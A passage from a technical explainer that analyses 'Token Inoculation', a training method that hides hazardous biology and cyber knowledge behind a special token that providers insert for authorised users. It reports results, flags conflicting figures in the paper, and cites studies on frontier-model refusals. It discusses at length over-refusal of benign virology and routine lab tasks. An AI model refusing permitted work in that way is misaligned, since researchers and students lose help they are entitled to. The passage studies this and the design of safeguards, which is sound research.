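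Lee and colleagues mark only the start of a hazardous sentence. In their experiments on toxic text, Korbak and colleagues instead tagged nearly every sentence as good or bad, so the next tag showed where the previous one stopped applying. In a Token Inoculation document, an unmarked sentence often follows a marked one, and the earlier [ino] is still in the model's context when it predicts the unmarked sentence. The model must learn from many examples that the token mostly applies to the words immediately after it.

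The training objective is ordinary next-token prediction with one change. Lee and colleagues leave out the loss at each position where the next token is [ino]:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t \,:\, x_t \neq \text{[ino]}} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The token stays in the text, so it can influence the prediction of everything that follows, but the model is not trained to predict the token itself. Token Inoculation keeps only one of the two terms in the conditional training objective, the term for predicting the text after the token.

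The loss excludes [ino] because a model that learns to predict a token also learns to write it. Without this mask, the model would learn to produce [ino] whenever a dangerous sentence seemed likely to come next, and could then unlock its own hazardous knowledge. With the mask, [ino] is never the target during training. At every other position, the ordinary loss lowers the probability of all tokens except the correct one, including [ino], so the model should become less likely to write it. The drawback is that developers can't use the predicted probability of [ino] to detect unsafe text as the model writes it, as Maini and colleagues did with their harm tag.

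### Giving a new token a starting point

A new vocabulary entry has no embedding, so the developer must supply one before training starts. The standard choice, according to *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation* (2026), is the average of the existing embeddings. For a vocabulary $V$ of $n$ tokens with embeddings $e_v$, that gives

$$e_{\text{[ino]}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v \in V} e_v.$$

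Random numbers are the obvious alternative, but *Token Distillation* (2025) cites several studies in which they did worse than more careful choices.

The developer can also average the vectors that the model uses to score possible next tokens, and give the new token that average. The new token's score is then the average of all the other scores. Because the model uses an exponential to convert scores into probabilities, the new token's probability is at most $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of existing tokens. This limit isn't guaranteed with a random vector. In a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the probability is less than one in 150,000, so adding the token barely changes what the model writes.

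A known weakness of averaging is that when a developer adds many tokens at once, they all start at the same point and the model can't tell them apart. This doesn't matter with a single token, but it could in an extension that Lee and colleagues propose, in which separate tokens would control separate fields.

[ino] starts with an average embedding, which contains no information about biology. Because the loss skips the token's own position, training adjusts this embedding only to make the words after it easier to predict. It adjusts the rest of the network at the same time. [ino] can thus come to represent a kind of content, unlike the meaningless trigger string that failed in Tan and colleagues' control experiment.

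### Fine-tuning on answers and refusals

After continued pretraining, [ino] has an association with a certain kind of biology but no connection with permission. A hazardous question would still get an answer with or without it. The third step adds that connection, using 9,589 examples:

| Kind of example | Number | Is [ino] present? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions and conversations | 7,089 | No | A normal answer |
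| Hazardous questions | 2,000 | Yes | The hazardous answer |
| A subset of the same hazardous questions | 500 | No | A refusal |

Lee and colleagues generated the hazardous questions from the forget corpus and kept those that scored at least 0.15 on the hazard axis. They used the same rule to select the sentences that carry the token, so any bias towards laboratory language affects both the token placement and the questions the model learns to refuse.

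A question that appears in both forms looks like this, with a placeholder for its content and B standing for the correct option:

| | Question | Added before the response | Response the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | *Hazardous question*, options A to D | [ino] | B |
| Refused | *The same question*, options A to D | Nothing | "I cannot select an answer for this question about biological threats." |

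The refusal shown is one that the trained Qwen model gave in testing. Because the questions are identical, the model cannot use their wording to decide which response to give. Only the token differs. SudoLM trained on similar pairs by direct preference optimisation. Token Inoculation uses plain supervised fine-tuning, which just makes the desired response more probable:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(q,y)\in G} \log p_\theta(y \mid q) \;-\; \sum_{(q,y)\in H} \log p_\theta(y \mid q, \text{[ino]}) \;-\; \sum_{(q,r)\in R} \log p_\theta(r \mid q).$$

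Here $q$ is a question, $y$ is an answer and $r$ is a refusal. $G$ is the general set, $H$ is the set of 2,000 hazardous questions paired with answers, and $R$ is the set of 500 paired with refusals.

The mask largely explains why a model trained on four times as many hazardous answers as refusals can still be expected to refuse. Lee and colleagues again exclude [ino] from the loss. Of the 2,500 responses to hazardous questions, 2,000 begin with the token, so if it were included, a model that learned to reproduce those proportions would start about 80% of its responses to such questions with [ino] and then answer. With the token masked, only the refusals teach the model how to begin a response to a hazardous question when no token is there. Each refusal also provides a whole sentence to learn from, while an answer is a single letter.

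The letter format keeps the experiment simple, but it is very different from how people use a chatbot. To train a model that writes out its answers, Lee and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rewrite the multiple-choice answers as single sentences, and in a further experiment as responses of about 84 words. A written answer gives the model much more hazardous content to learn during fine-tuning than a letter does. For the single-sentence version, they found a lower threshold of 0.05, which marks about 64.5% of sentences, worked best.

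Token Inoculation differs from inoculation prompting mainly in its 500 refusals, which directly train how the model responds when the marker is absent. Under inoculation prompting, that response depends on the model's existing behavior.

### The same recipe for cybersecurity

Lee and colleagues changed several parts of the procedure when they repeated it for cybersecurity, and a developer would probably have to make similar changes for each new field. The new axis runs from conceptual or defensive discussion to hands-on, low-level attack techniques, so they needed new keyword lists. They raised the threshold to 0.20, which marked 34.9% of sentences. They had 849 hazardous documents, compared with 5,000 in biology, and mixed them with 15,272 general documents and 4,173 on security.

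They added the security documents because harmless security knowledge is closer to the hazardous kind, and a model would otherwise refuse too much. For the same reason, they added 2,979 harmless security questions to the fine-tuning data. They also raised the number of refusals from 500 to 2,000, one for every hazardous answer. As in biology, the general set had 7,089 examples, with 4,089 from collections of conversations and common-sense questions and 3,000 school science questions. The biology recipe has no comparable set of harmless questions from its own field, so it relies more on the model to infer that it should answer an ordinary virology question.

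### Serving the model

In the last step, the developer puts the model online. Ordinary use requires no further setup because by default, without the token, the model refuses questions that resemble the hazardous ones from fine-tuning.

For an authorised user, the company's software adds [ino] at the very start of the model's response, where it appeared in fine-tuning, and the model continues from there. The user never handles the token. The model receives no information about who is asking or why, so the company must check identities and permissions before adding the token. It adds the same token for a laboratory approved to work on one virus as for one approved to work on another, and the token releases whatever the model associates with it.

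### Marks on knowledge the model already had

All of the models in the experiments had gone through ordinary pretraining and instruction tuning before training with the token began. Qwen2.5-14B had already learned its hazardous biology from unmarked text, quite possibly including some of the same papers, since they are public. Token Inoculation as tested is therefore a kind of continued pretraining that attaches a token to knowledge the model already has. Nothing in the procedure removes the earlier ways of accessing that knowledge.

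The earlier version of the paper concluded that the method acts during both "knowledge formation" and alignment. That claim is too strong for these models, because most of the relevant knowledge had already formed. The same version listed marking during pretraining from scratch as future work.

Starting late lets a developer apply the method to an existing model without repeating pretraining. It is not known whether starting early would tie the knowledge more tightly to the token. Korbak et al. and Maini et al. both found that early tags worked better, but their experiments mostly concerned behaviour and did not isolate the effect of timing.

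## How much safety does the token buy, and what does it cost in useful knowledge?

On Qwen2.5-14B, Token Inoculation removed about three quarters of the model's accuracy on hazardous biology and about a tenth of its accuracy on virology. It also scored better overall than ordinary refusal training on all five models Lee and colleagues tried. But the results were much weaker on two of those models, and the loss in harmless biology is larger than it appears from the headline figures.

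### SU-F1 and refusal selectivity

The paper's main score, SU-F1, combines a measure of safety with a measure of utility. Write $W$ for accuracy on WMDP-Bio and $X$ for accuracy on the adjacent domain, MMLU virology. The subscript 0 stands for the original chat model and $m$ for the model after training. Safety is the share of hazardous accuracy that training removed, utility is the share of virology accuracy that remains, and SU-F1 is their harmonic mean:

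$$S = 1 - \frac{W_m}{W_0}, \qquad U = \frac{X_m}{X_0}, \qquad \text{SU-F1} = \frac{2SU}{S+U}.$$

Token Inoculation took Qwen2.5-14B from 79.2% to 17.9% on WMDP-Bio and from 53.6% to 48.2% on virology, so

$$S = 1 - \frac{17.9}{79.2} = 0.774, \qquad U = \frac{48.2}{53.6} = 0.899, \qquad \text{SU-F1} = \frac{2 \times 0.774 \times 0.899}{0.774 + 0.899} \approx 0.832.$$

Lee and colleagues report 0.831, because they scored each of three training runs separately and averaged the scores.

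A harmonic mean is close to the smaller of its two parts when they differ a lot. A model that refuses every question has perfect safety and no utility, so it scores zero, as does the original model, which has perfect utility and no safety. A model that forgot all its biology and picked letters at random would get 25% on both tests, which gives a safety of 0.684, a utility of 0.466 and an SU-F1 of 0.55. A score around 0.5 is therefore no better than random guessing.

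SU-F1 also treats a refusal and a wrong answer alike. Refusal selectivity looks only at refusals:

$$\text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\text{refusal rate on benign questions}}{\text{refusal rate on hazardous questions}}.$$

Selectivity is 0 if the model refuses hazardous and other questions equally often, and 1 if it refuses only hazardous ones. In a chat test described below, the trained Qwen model refused 25.3% of virology questions and 86.3% of hazardous ones, a selectivity of 0.71. The measure means little without the refusal rates, since a model that refused a single hazardous question and nothing else would score 1.

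The refusal rate alone is no better as a measure. *RefusalBench* gave 19 models the same protein-design requests for harmless, borderline and dual-use targets. Some models refused almost none, while one refused 94.6%. The paper ranks the models by Youden's J, which subtracts the refusal rate on harmless requests from the rate on risky ones. Grok 4.20 ranked first by Youden's J, at 0.787, but seventh by refusal rate.

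### Problems with the virology test

The utility half of SU-F1 depends on a poor test. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each MMLU subject. They found errors in 57 of the 100 virology questions, compared with an estimated 6.5% of MMLU as a whole. About a third of the virology questions had a wrong answer marked as correct, and others were unclear or had several right answers. When they re-scored ten strong models, the models got 55% to 60% on the full virology sample but 86% to 93% on the questions without errors.

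Qwen2.5-14B's score of 53.6% is therefore already close to the best scores of much stronger models. The flawed questions also make over-refusal look less harmful than it is. A model that declines a question with a wrong answer key usually loses no mark, because its sensible answer would have been marked wrong anyway. The refusal rate on virology doesn't depend on the answer key, so it is a more reliable guide to what a user would notice.

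### Five models, three ways of training refusal

Lee and colleagues compared Token Inoculation with two other methods that leave the knowledge in the weights. Plain refusal training uses the same kinds of general questions and refusals but leaves out the hazardous answers, so it is a good test of what those answers add. The other method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which SudoLM used with a key. Here there is no key, and the model simply learns to prefer a refusal to an answer. Each method started from the same chat model and ran three times with different random seeds. The SU-F1 scores below are averages with standard deviations:

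| Model | Token Inoculation | Plain refusal training | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.831 ± 0.031 | 0.421 ± 0.353 | 0.537 ± 0.120 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.722 ± 0.034 | 0.192 ± 0.111 | 0.351 ± 0.243 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.725 ± 0.018 | 0.570 ± 0.212 | 0.480 ± 0.153 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.639 ± 0.063 | 0.483 ± 0.225 | 0.210 ± 0.363 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.794 ± 0.031 | 0.761 ± 0.156 | 0.373 ± 0.140 |

The accuracies behind these scores show how the methods differ. In each cell below, the first number is WMDP-Bio accuracy, where lower is safer, and the second is general MMLU accuracy, where higher is better:

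| Model | Original | Token Inoculation | Plain refusal training | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.2 / 79.7 | 17.9 / 74.2 | 1.9 / 47.9 | 37.5 / 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8 / 75.8 | 26.4 / 71.0 | 1.8 / 42.1 | 54.8 / 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.6 / 63.9 | 17.4 / 49.8 | 5.0 / 42.2 | 28.9 / 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.8 / 71.9 | 30.2 / 56.2 | 5.8 / 42.4 | 59.7 / 65.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | 75.8 / 73.2 | 22.1 / 74.1 | 7.5 / 59.5 | 57.2 / 76.0 |

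Plain refusal training is the safest of the three on every model, but it makes the models refuse so many other questions that their general accuracy drops to between 42% and 60%. DPO mostly has the opposite problem and leaves a lot of hazardous accuracy in place. On Qwen2.5-14B, DPO does badly on both safety and general accuracy, and scores slightly below the hypothetical model that guesses at random.

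Token Inoculation has the highest SU-F1 in every row, including against the unlearning methods the paper tested. Its margin over plain refusal training is less certain than the averages suggest, because plain refusal's scores varied so much between runs. For three runs to average 0.421 with a standard deviation of 0.353, at least one must have scored 0.22 or less and at least one 0.62 or more. On individual models, three runs are enough to show a clear difference between the two methods only for Qwen2.5-7B, and the two are practically tied on Phi-4-14B. Still, Token Inoculation is unlikely to have scored higher on all five models by luck, and its results hardly change with the seed, which matters to a developer who can afford to train a large model only once.

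The tuning may also have favoured Token Inoculation. Lee and colleagues tried several settings for each method and kept the one with the highest SU-F1. They varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, for Token Inoculation, and the number of refusals, from 250 to 2,000, for plain refusal training. A lower learning rate might have made plain refusal training less prone to collapse.

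### Two sets of scores in one paper

The latest version of the paper gives some of these scores twice, and some of the pairs don't match. Token Inoculation on Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 0.563 in an appendix that examines the stages of the method, but 0.725 in the main table. Its 7B scores are close (0.706 and 0.722), and its 14B scores are identical. Plain refusal training scores 0.256 at 1.5B and 0.642 at 14B in the appendix, but 0.570 and 0.421 in the main table.

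The difference between the main table and the appendix affects two conclusions. In the appendix, Token Inoculation improves steadily with model size, but in the main table it does equally well at 1.5B and 7B and improves only at 14B. Its lead over plain refusal training at 14B is 0.41 in the main table but 0.19 in the appendix.

The smaller lead may better reflect a typical run. The paper describes plain refusal training at 14B as halving virology accuracy. A utility of 0.5, combined with the safety of 0.976 implied by a hazardous accuracy of 1.9%, gives an SU-F1 of 0.66, close to the appendix figure. By that score, Token Inoculation is still the better method and a good one, but plain refusal training would be mediocre rather than broken.

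### Does the model keep 93% of its general accuracy?

The paper's abstract says that Token Inoculation "holds hazardous accuracy near 18%" and retains 93% of the original model's MMLU performance, across all the sizes and model families. Dividing the general accuracy after training by the accuracy before gives a more mixed picture:

| Model | General accuracy kept | Hazardous accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
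| Qwen2.5-14B | 93% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 78% | 30.2% |
| Phi-4-14B | 101% | 22.1% |

Only Qwen2.5-14B's results match both halves of the claim. Llama 3.1-8B did poorly on both. Its general accuracy fell from 71.9% to 56.2%, and it still answered 30.2% of the hazardous questions correctly. Qwen2.5-1.5B became about as safe as the 14B model, but its general accuracy fell from 63.9% to 49.8%.

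"General accuracy" is a weighted average over only biology, virology and the subjects outside science and engineering, so it would not reflect a loss in mathematics or physics. Gains in one part can also hide losses in another. In the chat test, Phi-4-14B's biology accuracy fell from 85.5% to 73.7%, but its general accuracy shows no loss because its accuracy on non-science subjects rose from 70.2% to 88.3%. That rise probably comes from the general fine-tuning examples, which would have given the model practice with short questions, rather than from the token.

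### Turning the knowledge on and off in chat

For the chat test, Lee and colleagues trained three models in the format that chat services use, with markers around each turn of the conversation. They asked the same multiple-choice questions with and without [ino] at the start of the response:

| Model | Condition | WMDP-Bio | General biology | Virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 79.2% | 89.6% | 53.6% |
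| | With token | 80.4% | 84.9% | 53.6% |
| | Without token | 10.1% | 66.4% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Original | 69.8% | 77.3% | 46.4% |
| | With token | 70.7% | 73.9% | 49.4% |
| | Without token | 17.6% | 66.5% | 38.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | Original | 75.8% | 85.5% | 48.8% |
| | With token | 72.9% | 82.9% | 53.0% |
| | Without token | 9.9% | 73.7% | 42.8% |

The switch works on all three. Accuracy on hazardous questions is within three points of the original model's when the token is present, and the models refuse 78% to 86% of these questions when it is absent.

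Ordinary users, who don't have the token, lose useful knowledge mainly in biology. Without the token, Qwen2.5-14B refused 20.4% of general biology questions and 25.3% of virology questions, and its general biology accuracy was 23 points lower than the original model's. About five of those points were lost even with the token present, so they come from the training itself. The other 18.5 were lost only without the token, because the model refused to answer. If the model is equally accurate with or without the token on the questions it does answer, it would have got about nine in ten of the refused general biology questions right.

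In virology, the same comparison shows a loss of only 8.4 points from refusing a quarter of the questions, so the model would have got only about a third of those right, perhaps partly because the answer key is faulty. SU-F1 therefore falls by about a sixth in virology, even though a student using the model would find one question in four refused. Phi-4-14B refused fewer questions, 13.1% in biology and 15.7% in virology, and was no less safe than Qwen.

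Approved users could probably leave the token on all the time. On non-science subjects, Qwen2.5-14B scored 89.1% with it and 89.2% without. Llama 3.1-8B did much better on those subjects with the token (80.7%) than without (66.5%), though it refused hardly any of the questions either way. This may be because [ino] always comes directly before the answer letter in the fine-tuning data, so a small model could learn that the token means "a letter comes next" as well as "hazardous biology is allowed". The test asks only for a letter, so it can't show whether an approved virologist would get a complete and accurate explanation.

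### Where the refusals fall

Lee and colleagues wanted to see why Qwen2.5-14B refuses fewer harmless virology questions after Token Inoculation than after plain refusal training, so they examined both versions' internal activity just before each response. They used the two-dimensional plot in which hazardous and ordinary virology questions overlap. Its main axis runs roughly from typical virology questions to typical hazardous ones, so each question has a position on a line from benign to hazardous.

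After plain refusal training, a question's position on that line largely determined whether the model refused it. Near the hazardous end, the model refused virology questions as often as truly hazardous questions at the same position, and both rates reached 100%. After Token Inoculation, the refusal rate for hazardous questions still approached 100%, but the rate for virology questions at the same position never rose much above a third. The model refused 97 of the 166 virology questions after plain refusal training and 33 after Token Inoculation.

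The second model must be using information that the line leaves out. Lee and colleagues suggest that it refuses based on the answer it would have given, which it can predict because it was also trained on the answers. The picture is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it, since other differences between the questions could separate them equally well.

### Written answers

Lee and colleagues also removed the answer options and had the models write their answers. They retrained the Token Inoculation and plain refusal models on written responses, and an AI judge labelled each answer as correct, refused or incorrect:

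| | Original | Token Inoculation | Plain refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous questions refused | 0.5% | 87.9% | 94.7% |
| Hazardous questions correct | 42.7% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Virology questions refused | 0.0% | 30.1% | 48.2% |
| Virology questions correct | 34.3% | 29.5% | 21.7% |
| SU-F1 | – | 0.868 | 0.760 |

The pattern is the same as before, but the gap is smaller. Plain refusal training is again safer. Three further AI judges flagged usable hazardous detail in 3.5% of its responses, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation. Token Inoculation refuses far fewer virology questions, and its selectivity is 0.66, compared with 0.49 for refusal training. But it still refuses 30.1% of those questions, which is a large loss for the public and a larger one than in the multiple-choice tests.

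Each method had only one run here. The difference in correct virology answers is 13 out of 166 questions, and plain refusal training varied so much between seeds in the main experiment that a second run might have eliminated or doubled that difference.

The three labels also don't include one for a response that expresses reservations and then helps. *RefusalBench* found that pattern on dual-use requests in nine of 18 frontier models. If such a response to a hazardous question misses the expected answer, it might be labeled "incorrect" and still be useful to someone planning harm.

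### Cybersecurity

The cybersecurity experiment tests whether the method works in a second field. According to an earlier version of the paper, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 49.5% to 10.9% on WMDP-Cyber, the benchmark's hacking questions, and from 83.0% to 69.0% on MMLU's computer security questions. These results give a safety of 0.78, a utility of 0.83 and an SU-F1 of about 0.80, close to the biology result. A variant of DPO left hazardous accuracy at 51.4%, no lower than before training. The latest version plots the results instead of listing them, and again shows that Token Inoculation keeps more useful knowledge than the other methods at the same level of hazardous accuracy.

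The model received more training support for computer security than for biology, including thousands of harmless security documents and questions. About half of the questions were multiple-choice questions on defensive computer security, very similar to those in the utility test. The model still lost a sixth of its accuracy on that test.

The transfer is therefore encouraging but not automatic. An obvious experiment for biology is to add harmless virology questions to the fine-tuning data. If a few thousand of them lowered the 25% refusal rate, ordinary users could avoid much of the loss of useful knowledge.

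### Long tasks and filters outside the model

All these tests ask one question at a time. Biologists increasingly give AI agents whole jobs that involve reading data files, running programs and planning experiments. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, point out that a refusal at any step can make such a job fail. Suppose an agent had to get through five steps, each with the 25.3% chance of refusal that Qwen2.5-14B showed in virology. If the refusals were independent, it would finish only about 23% of the time:

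$$(1 - 0.253)^5 \approx 0.23.$$

In practice, refusals cluster around certain topics, so some jobs would run without a refusal and others would fail every time. A refusal rate that is only annoying in conversation could still make an agent unusable for virology.

Wintermute and colleagues tested frontier models on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that hide a hazard. One routine task asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, much as in antivenom research. One of the fictional tasks asks the agent to produce the protein in an attached file, and the agent has to examine the sequence to discover that it is a toxin. Nearly all of the 16 combinations of model and agent software refused the routine tasks more often than the dangerous ones. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the dangerous ones.

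Token Inoculation might do no better on the hidden hazards, because the model learns refusal from questions worded like laboratory research and is not trained to look for danger in a file.

Most of the refusals in that study came from filters that companies run outside the model. For GPT-5.5, for example, a filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined only 4%. A control token changes only the model's behavior, so if a company also uses such a filter, giving an approved laboratory the token would achieve little unless the company relaxed the filter too.

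### Human users and larger models

Lee and colleagues did not test their models with people, so it isn't known how much less dangerous a model is in the hands of someone with bad intentions when its hazardous accuracy drops from 79.2% to 17.9%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a large randomised trial in a physical laboratory, found that novices who used language models more did not perform better. The trial's results did not match what benchmarks had suggested, and one proposed explanation is that novices can't tell when an answer is wrong or incomplete. If so, hazardous accuracy may overstate how much the original model would help a novice, and the token would prevent less harm than the scores imply. A skilled user might get much more from the same answers.

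A more informative test would give people the locked and unlocked versions of one model and compare what they achieve. Researchers could adapt the design of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). The study recruited 10 novices from fields such as English and philosophy for written and multiple-choice tasks, and 47 with programming experience for longer ones, including virology tasks that involve working with an agent. The participants using the unlocked version would have to include working virologists, since the token is supposed to serve them.

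Frontier models know far more biology than the largest models in the experiments, which have 14 billion weights. *RefusalBench* cites a test on which OpenAI's o3, now an older model, outperformed 94% of expert virologists in their own specialities. Greater knowledge could help a model tell hazardous questions from harmless ones, as Lee and colleagues expect, but it would also let the model reveal more each time it failed to refuse. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger from results between 1.5 and 14 billion weights, particularly as the paper's two sets of scores conflict on whether size helped between 1.5 and 7 billion.

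## Does marking the pretraining text matter, or would fine-tuning be enough?

Lee and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning alone would be enough, which would spare developers the work of marking the pretraining text. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-14B with [ino] only in the fine-tuning data. Without the token, this version answered about twice as many hazardous questions correctly as the model trained with the full method.

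### Removing the marks

The version without marks was trained on the same kinds of documents in continued pretraining, followed by the usual fine-tuning. Its hazardous accuracy fell from 79.2% to 36.9%, compared with 17.9% for the full method. Its virology accuracy was 50.4%, compared with 48.2% for the full method, a difference of about four questions out of 166.

Plain refusal training, with neither marks nor hazardous answers, left hazardous accuracy at 1.9% but halved virology accuracy. Adding the hazardous answers brought virology accuracy back up but also raised hazardous accuracy by 35 points. Adding the marks then lowered hazardous accuracy by 19 points, with almost no loss in virology accuracy. So the hazardous answers seem to stop refusals from spreading to virology questions, and the marks make the remaining refusals stronger.

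The SU-F1 scores cover three sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and hazardous answers | 0.563 | 0.706 | 0.831 |
| Hazardous answers, no marks | 0.552 | 0.428 | 0.681 |
| Neither (plain refusal training) | 0.256 | 0.192 | 0.642 |

At 14B, the models in the last two rows score about the same, although one answers too many hazardous questions and the other refuses too many harmless ones.

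The marks also made training more predictable. With them, the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.03 at every size. Without them, it reached 0.198 at 7B, so a developer might get a fairly good model or a useless one depending on the seed. At 1.5B the marks barely changed the score in this table, but the benefit would be 0.17 using the full method's higher score from the main results.

The comparison isolates the effect of the marks well, but it doesn't quite show whether fine-tuning would be enough. The unmarked version still trained on thousands of hazardous papers with no token in them, which might have made it more likely to give hazardous answers without the token. A model fine-tuned without first training on those papers might refuse more often.

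The number of refusals could matter too. The standard recipe uses 500, but Lee and colleagues used 2,000 for Phi-4-14B and for cybersecurity. For the unmarked version, they tuned only the learning rate. Using 2,000 refusals there might have closed some of the gap, though perhaps with worse results on virology.

Skipping continued pretraining would save little computing, because the biology stage covers 15,000 documents, each cut off at 2,048 tokens, for a total of at most 31 million tokens. The main difficulty in marking the text is deciding which parts to mark.

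### How much text to mark

Lee and colleagues varied the threshold on the hazard score to see how the share of marked sentences affects the result. SU-F1 was 0.701 with nothing marked and peaked at 0.831 with 40.5% of the sentences marked. (The 0.701 should match the 0.681 in the table above, since the condition is the same. The difference gives some idea of the noise.)

When the rule marked only 25% of sentences, accuracy on hazardous questions rose. The marked sentences described hazardous laboratory manipulation, but the model trained on other hazardous sentences as ordinary text, so the token covered less biology than the model was supposed to refuse. When the rule marked 86%, virology accuracy fell. The marks then covered biology broadly, so the model probably learned to refuse most of the subject when the token was missing.

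According to Lee and colleagues, the best threshold matches the hazard level of the fine-tuning questions. It was 0.15 for multiple choice and 0.05 for written answers. The 0.05 threshold marks about 64.5% of sentences, and 99.9% of the written-answer questions score at least that high.

Another explanation fits equally well. A mark tells the model most about a sentence when about half of all sentences carry one. If the rule marks a share $p$ of sentences, the presence or absence of a mark conveys

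$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That comes to 0.81 bits at 25%, 0.97 at 40.5%, 0.94 at 64.5% and 0.58 at 86%. Both peaks fall at the shares where marks are most informative. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to change the hazard level of the questions and see whether the best threshold moves with it.

The marks mattered less when the model wrote out its answers, probably because written answers already show the model what kind of content follows [ino]. A real chatbot would have to train on written answers, so a developer would probably gain less from the marks than the 19 points measured in the multiple-choice test.

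### What the token changes inside the model

Lee and colleagues also compared the two versions' internal activity using a technique called the logit lens. Each version passes its input through 48 layers and converts the last layer's output into scores, or logits, for the possible next tokens. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the output of an earlier layer, here the 45th, to give a rough idea of which words the model would predict at that point.

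They measured how adding [ino] changed word scores on hazardous questions. A change of $d$ in a word's score multiplies its odds relative to a word whose score stays the same by $e^d$. In the full method, the token lowered the score of "Sorry" by 5.5 and "Cannot" by 4.7, which cuts the odds of each to less than a hundredth of their previous value. It also raised the score of "virus" by 2.5, which multiplies its odds by about twelve, and "HSV" (herpes simplex virus) by 1.1.

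In the version without marks, the token still lowered "Cannot" by 4.2, but "virus" barely changed (−0.1) and "bacteria" fell by 2.7. Lee and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning alone creates a switch for refusal, and that the marks determine which domain the switch affects.

This reading is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the marks improve safety when the token is absent, because the measurements only cover what happens when it is present. The model may learn from the marks to treat hazardous biology as a single category. The 500 refusals might then generalise to the whole category and not just to questions that resemble those 500, but the logit lens doesn't test this.

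### Does tagging hide knowledge by itself?

In theory, marks could hide hazardous text even without refusal training. Suppose a model trains from scratch on documents in which [ino] comes before every hazardous sentence. The loss skips each position where [ino] comes next, so after a context $c$ with no token in it, the model only ever trains on unmarked sentences. If it learned perfectly, it would give an unmarked sentence $s$ the probability

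$$p_\theta(s \mid c) = \frac{p(s \mid c)}{\sum_{s' \text{ unmarked}} p(s' \mid c)},$$

where $p$ is the true frequency in the text, and it would give every marked sentence a probability of zero.

But the formula applies only to continuing documents like those in training. A four-option multiple-choice question is a different kind of text, and the facts needed to answer it are still in the weights. The formula also doesn't produce refusals, because the model would write a harmless sentence where a hazardous one belongs.

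Experiments on metadata conditioning suggest that models can mostly use what they learned under a tag when the tag is gone. In this technique, developers put information about each document, such as its web address, in front of the text during pretraining. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained models with 1.6 billion weights on 160 billion tokens and tested them on ten tasks without any addresses:

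| Documents with a web address | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| All | 50.3% |
| 90%, mixed throughout | 56.4% |
| The first 90%, then none | 56.7% |

The model in the second row had always seen an address in training and did worse without one, probably because it was unused to text without addresses rather than because the tags hid its knowledge. A final tenth of training without addresses, which Gao and colleagues call a cooldown, more than made up for the drop. That tenth could hardly have retaught the model everything it had learned in the other nine, so the knowledge was probably there all along.

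Other studies also found that models perform well without tags if some of their training text was untagged. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, left 10% of their text untagged throughout training. Their model averaged 46.9% when tested without URLs or worked examples, compared with 46.7% for an ordinary model. They could not, however, reproduce the benefit of the cooldown recipe. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, labelled documents by quality and found that a model with 7.5 billion weights did about as well as an ordinary one when tested without labels. Token Inoculation also mixes marked and unmarked text, so marking alone would probably not make the knowledge unavailable.

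All these studies measured general ability. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested particular facts, so it is closer to the problem of hazardous knowledge. It used questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. Some models were trained with a tag in front of each news article giving its source and country, and others without. *MAPLE* then asked each question for two countries and checked whether the model's preference shifted towards the right answer both times. When the prompt included the country, the 3-billion-weight model trained with tags did this for 24.1% of the pairs, and the one trained without tags did it for 21.4%. Pretraining with tags therefore tied facts to countries only slightly more tightly than ordinary pretraining did.

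### What a model loses when it relies on tags

Training with tags can have a drawback that is easy to miss. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied it in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using artificial languages whose rules they controlled. Each sentence came from one of 32 grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. Half of the training sentences had tags showing some or all of these choices.

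When the researchers left the tags out at test time, the tagged model's average prediction loss was no different from that of a model trained without tags. When they supplied the tags, the loss was much lower. But without the tags, the tagged model was worse at working out from a few symbols which grammar it was dealing with. Given the first five symbols of a sentence, the model trained without tags completed it grammatically 81% of the time, while the one trained with full tags never did. With 25 symbols, the two were about equal (82% and 83%).

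This could matter for Token Inoculation because a model without the token has to recognise a hazardous question from its wording. Marking clearly didn't ruin that ability in Qwen2.5-14B, which refused more hazardous questions when trained with marks than without. But a multiple-choice question with four options gives the model much more text to judge from than a user's question of six or seven words, so marks might help less with short questions.

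On the whole, these results suggest that the refusal examples, not the marks, teach the model to refuse when [ino] is absent. A direct test would keep the marks and remove the 500 refusals. Lee and colleagues report the reverse test, with refusals but no marks.

### Tags that change what a model absorbs

A tag can also affect how much a model learns from the text that follows it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) showed this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and two tags made of random letters.

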